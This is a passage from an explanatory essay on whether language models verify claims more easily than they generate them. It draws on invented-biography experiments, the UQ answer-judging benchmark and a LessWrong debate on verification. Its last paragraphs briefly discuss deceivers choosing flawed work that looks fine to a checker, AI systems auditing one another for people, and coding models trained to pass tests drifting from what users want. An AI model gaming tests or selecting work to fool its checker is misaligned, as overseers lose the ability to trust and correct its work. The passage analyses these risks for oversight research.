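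In a companion study, Allen-Zhu and Li had found that a model trained on one version of each biography correctly answered only 9.7 per cent of simple questions about people it had seen no questions about in training. A model trained on five differently worded versions, with the sentences shuffled, answered over 96 per cent. They used the second model for the harder tasks, so a missing fact could not explain a failure.

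They then trained the models on questions about some of the people and tested them on others, whose biographies the models had read. There were four kinds of question:

- **Retrieval** asks for part of a fact or for two facts at once, such as Anya's birth year, or her employer and birth city.
- **Classification** asks which category a fact falls into, such as whether Anya was born in an even month.
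- **Comparison** sets two people side by side. For example, it asks whether Anya's major is "luckier" than Sabrina's, using a made-up luck score for each of 100 majors.
- **Inverse search** gives the facts and asks for the person's name.

In some runs, half of the training examples included the relevant fact before the answer ("October. Yes."). At test time, the researchers could make these models either write the fact first or answer immediately. The table shows results after training on questions about 10,000 or 50,000 people.

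| Question | People in training questions | Always giving the commonest answer | Replying at once | Writing the fact first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even birth month? | 10,000 | 50.0% | 75.9% | 94.2% |
| Even birth month? | 50,000 | 50.0% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
| Luckier major? | 50,000 | 50.5% | 53.9% | 99.6% |
| Difference in luck between majors | 50,000 | 1.0% | 1.1% | 98.4% |

The models could state nearly everyone's birth date, so *r* was close to 1. But after training on 10,000 people, their corrected score on even months was only 52 per cent, a verification advantage of about minus 48 points. The last column shows that the models had learned the rules as well as the facts, but they could not retrieve a fact and apply a rule to it in one go.

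Practice with written-out facts improved immediate replies only slightly, raising accuracy on the luckier-major question from 53.9 to 55.0 per cent. Larger models were barely above chance at comparing majors even after 2.5 million training questions. Accuracy on the even-month question did improve with practice, perhaps because there are only twelve months to learn.

When the models wrote the fact first, the formula above fitted well. After training on 10,000 people, they wrote the right month 91.0 per cent of the time. Allen-Zhu and Li calculated that, if the models guessed whenever the month was wrong, they should answer 95.5 per cent of the even-month questions correctly. They answered 94.2 per cent correctly.

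The experiment didn't include claims that contain the fact, such as "Was Anya born on October 2, 1996?" The evidence about those comes from Davidson and colleagues, who found that models learned to verify invented facts before they could produce them. They deliberately chose facts that needed no further reasoning. A direct test would give the same model both kinds of claim about the same people.

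Some claims fall between the two kinds. Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model could give a full birth date and still fail to give the year alone. In the biographies, the year always followed the month and day, and the model apparently had to produce those first. "Was she born in 1996?" therefore contains the year, but not the month and day that lead to it.

### When a candidate turns the question round

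Inverse search was the hardest task. The models almost never named the right person, even when the question gave all six facts and asked only for a first name. They succeeded only when the training biographies had put some of the facts before the name. GPT-4 had similar trouble with real text. Given a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, it produced the next sentence 65.9 per cent of the time but the previous one only 0.8 per cent.

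A candidate answer should help a great deal with these judgements. To answer "Who was born on October 2, 1996 in Princeton?", a model has to search from the facts to the name. If it is asked "Was it Anya Briar Forger?", it already has the name and can retrieve the facts in the order it learned them. It then has to compare those facts with the question, so it would probably do best if it wrote them out. Allen-Zhu and Li didn't test this.

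Written reasoning can also overcome the problem without a candidate answer. GPT-4 found the Bible verse before a given one by writing down the verse's number, subtracting one and retrieving the text for the new number. In Calderon and colleagues' tests on Wikipedia facts, thinking raised GPT-5's accuracy by 19 points on reverse questions and by 12 points on direct ones.

### Larger models

Allen-Zhu and Li also asked GPT-4 which of two people with Wikipedia biographies was born earlier. It could give the birth dates 99 per cent of the time. When it answered without writing them out, it was right 71.1 per cent of the time for people born between 1900 and 1950, but only 52.3 per cent for those born between 1900 and 1910. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that the amount of training data explains the difference. A rough sense of when people lived could also explain it. If births are spread evenly, two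 people born in the same decade are about three years apart on average, compared with about 17 years for two people born in the same half-century.

GPT-4 is now an old model, and current reasoning models can write out the facts before they answer. The closest later experiments test what models can do without that step.

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, rebuilt the invented biographies and gave each person a closest friend and an enemy. Their models correctly answered 97 per cent of questions about single facts but only about 1 per cent of questions such as "When was Zinedine's closest friend born?" The researchers then added texts combining two facts to the pretraining data, in nine mixtures. The best mixture raised accuracy on two-fact questions to 76 per cent for people who had appeared in such texts but not in the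 later question training. For people who had never appeared in such texts, accuracy stayed at 1 to 2 per cent with every mixture. The models seem to have learned particular combinations rather than a general skill of combining facts, though the largest had only 774 million weights.

Bigger models do somewhat better. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models including GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on invented facts, couldn't combine two of those facts without written steps, but could sometimes combine one with a fact they had learned in the ordinary way. Judging whether a new acquaintance was born in an even month is a task of the second kind, because the birth month is new information but the number of each month is common knowledge. Claims that follow from one obscure fact and one common one may therefore be easier for a large model than the results with invented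 luck scores suggest.

Language models can also struggle when the prompt contains all the facts they need. Allen-Zhu (2026) tested this in a later part of the same series, *Physics of Language Models*. Three sentences gave people's birth years, three more each stated that another person was born in the same year as one of the first three, and the question asked for a birth year. Guessing would be right a third of the time, and base models with up to 8 billion weights did not reliably beat this. The best reached about 50 per cent, but most of its advantage over guessing disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text were added. Allen-Zhu recommends adding examples of this kind of reasoning early in pretraining, because it can be hard to teach afterwards.

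### Checking steps instead of facts

A written argument or calculation is a different kind of candidate, because the checker can follow the steps without remembering the answer. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) gives the example of recovering two 1,000-digit prime numbers from their product. Finding them is practically impossible, but anyone with a computer can check a proposed pair in a split second by multiplying them. Like a sudoku, this is an example of the computational gap.

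Checking an argument without redoing it depends on the steps being there to check. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), a theoretical paper about models that reason in writing, considers an argument with a gap that only serial work can fill, where each operation needs the result of the one before. A judge that does little computation of its own cannot grade the missing step without redoing that work. It has to produce the step before judging it, much as it has to recall a fact before answering the even-month question.

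*UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents 500 questions that had gone unanswered for at least two years on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Since these have no known answers, the researchers tested how well models check answers using 500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions too hard for most models to answer. Models answered the questions and judged one another's answers. As models improved, their accuracy at judging grew faster than their accuracy at answering. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 answered 20 per cent of the questions correctly but judged 65 per cent of answers correctly.

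Those two percentages aren't directly comparable, because most of the answers were wrong. The rates Nie and colleagues report for their later tests imply that only about 13 per cent of the candidate answers were right. A judge that rejected everything would have scored about 87 per cent, better than any method they tried. The table shows calculations of how well some of the judges separated right answers from wrong ones.

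| Judge | Judgements correct | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, simple prompt | 24% | 97% | 13% | 10% |
| o3, simple prompt | 58% | 78% | 55% | 34% |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, repeated checks, both must accept | 85% | 25% | 94% | 19% |
| Rejecting everything | 87% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Much of the improvement in judging from o3-mini to o3 came from greater strictness, which helps when most answers are wrong. But the corrected score still rose by about 24 points. Since o3 answered only 20 per cent of the questions correctly, its accuracy at answering can't have risen by more than 20 points. So judging still improved faster than answering after the correction, though only narrowly and for one pair of models.

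The advantage also remains, since o3's corrected score for judging is 14 points above its score for answering. Remembering the answers is unlikely to explain this, because a model has to work out most of the answers to questions like these. Competition among answers could still explain it. o3's judgements imply a d′ of about 0.9, and at that level it would pick the right answer over about 20 rivals a fifth of the time. Whichever explanation holds, checking isn't just a by-product of answering well, since Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered more questions correctly than o3, but o3 judged answers better when both used the simple prompt.

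The strictest method in the table is more useful than its corrected score suggests if a person will check the answers it accepts. It accepted 40 answers, of which 16 were right, raising the share of right answers from 13 to 40 per cent. But it also rejected three quarters of the right answers.

On the unsolved questions, the results were weaker. A method based on o3 accepted 144 answers. People could check 91 of them and found 10 to be right. A common fault that the method missed was citing publications that don't exist. To catch this, the checker has to know the literature or look up the reference, because following the argument step by step doesn't reveal it. Memory therefore matters even in a task that seems to be about reasoning.

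### Is checking easier in general?

*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* describes checking as easier than solving almost everywhere. *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that this intuition comes from a biased sample of problems. People who think about P and NP are used to checking being easier than solving, but every problem in NP is easy to check by definition.

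The post's counterexample concerns computer programs that halt, meaning they eventually stop running. Writing one is trivial, but no procedure can determine for every program whether it halts, so here checking is much harder than generating.

One commenter offers a simpler example based on the same multiplication as the prime-number puzzle. Anyone can multiply two large primes, but someone who receives only the result has to factor it to check that it is the product of two large primes. If the primes come with the number, checking is easy. Another commenter argues that this is what "verify" means in computer science, where the checker examines a proof supplied with the solution. The person who wrote the halting program supplied no proof.

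The main reply in the comments is that the halting example compares making an easy case with judging the hardest one. A person asked to make a pile of sand more than six inches tall can make it twelve inches. A pile barely over six inches is hard to judge, but the judge can ask for a taller one, just as a person who receives a baffling program can ask for a simpler one. The commenter thinks everyday experience supports this, since reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, and catching fraud often takes far less effort than committing it.

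Sending work back protects the judge only when the work looks doubtful. Someone who wants to deceive the judge will look for work that looks fine but is flawed. Reviewing papers seems easy because nobody expects reviewers to catch every error. But someone checking a program's security must consider every possible input, because the program is secure only if it is safe for all of them.

The commenter responds that delegating work requires only a meaningful chance of catching fraud, not certainty. Finding a security hole is hard, but checking one is usually easy once someone has pointed it out, so one AI system could look for flaws in another's work and people could judge its reports. Another reader objects that fixing each reported flaw doesn't show that none are left. The evidence is also disputed. If people couldn't recognize some flaws even when shown them, we would mostly not notice those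 flaws, so the lack of known examples proves little. The commenter suggests looking at cases where the truth comes out independently, such as a disputed security hole that someone can demonstrate by attacking the program.

Most of the disagreement is about which candidates the checker will be given. Checking is usually easier when the work comes with its reasons and has not been selected to fool the checker. Work can be selected this way without anyone intending to deceive. *The Verification Horizon* argues that for AI systems that write software, checking the code has become harder than writing it. Any test only approximates what the user wants, and training a model to pass the test makes the approximation worse.
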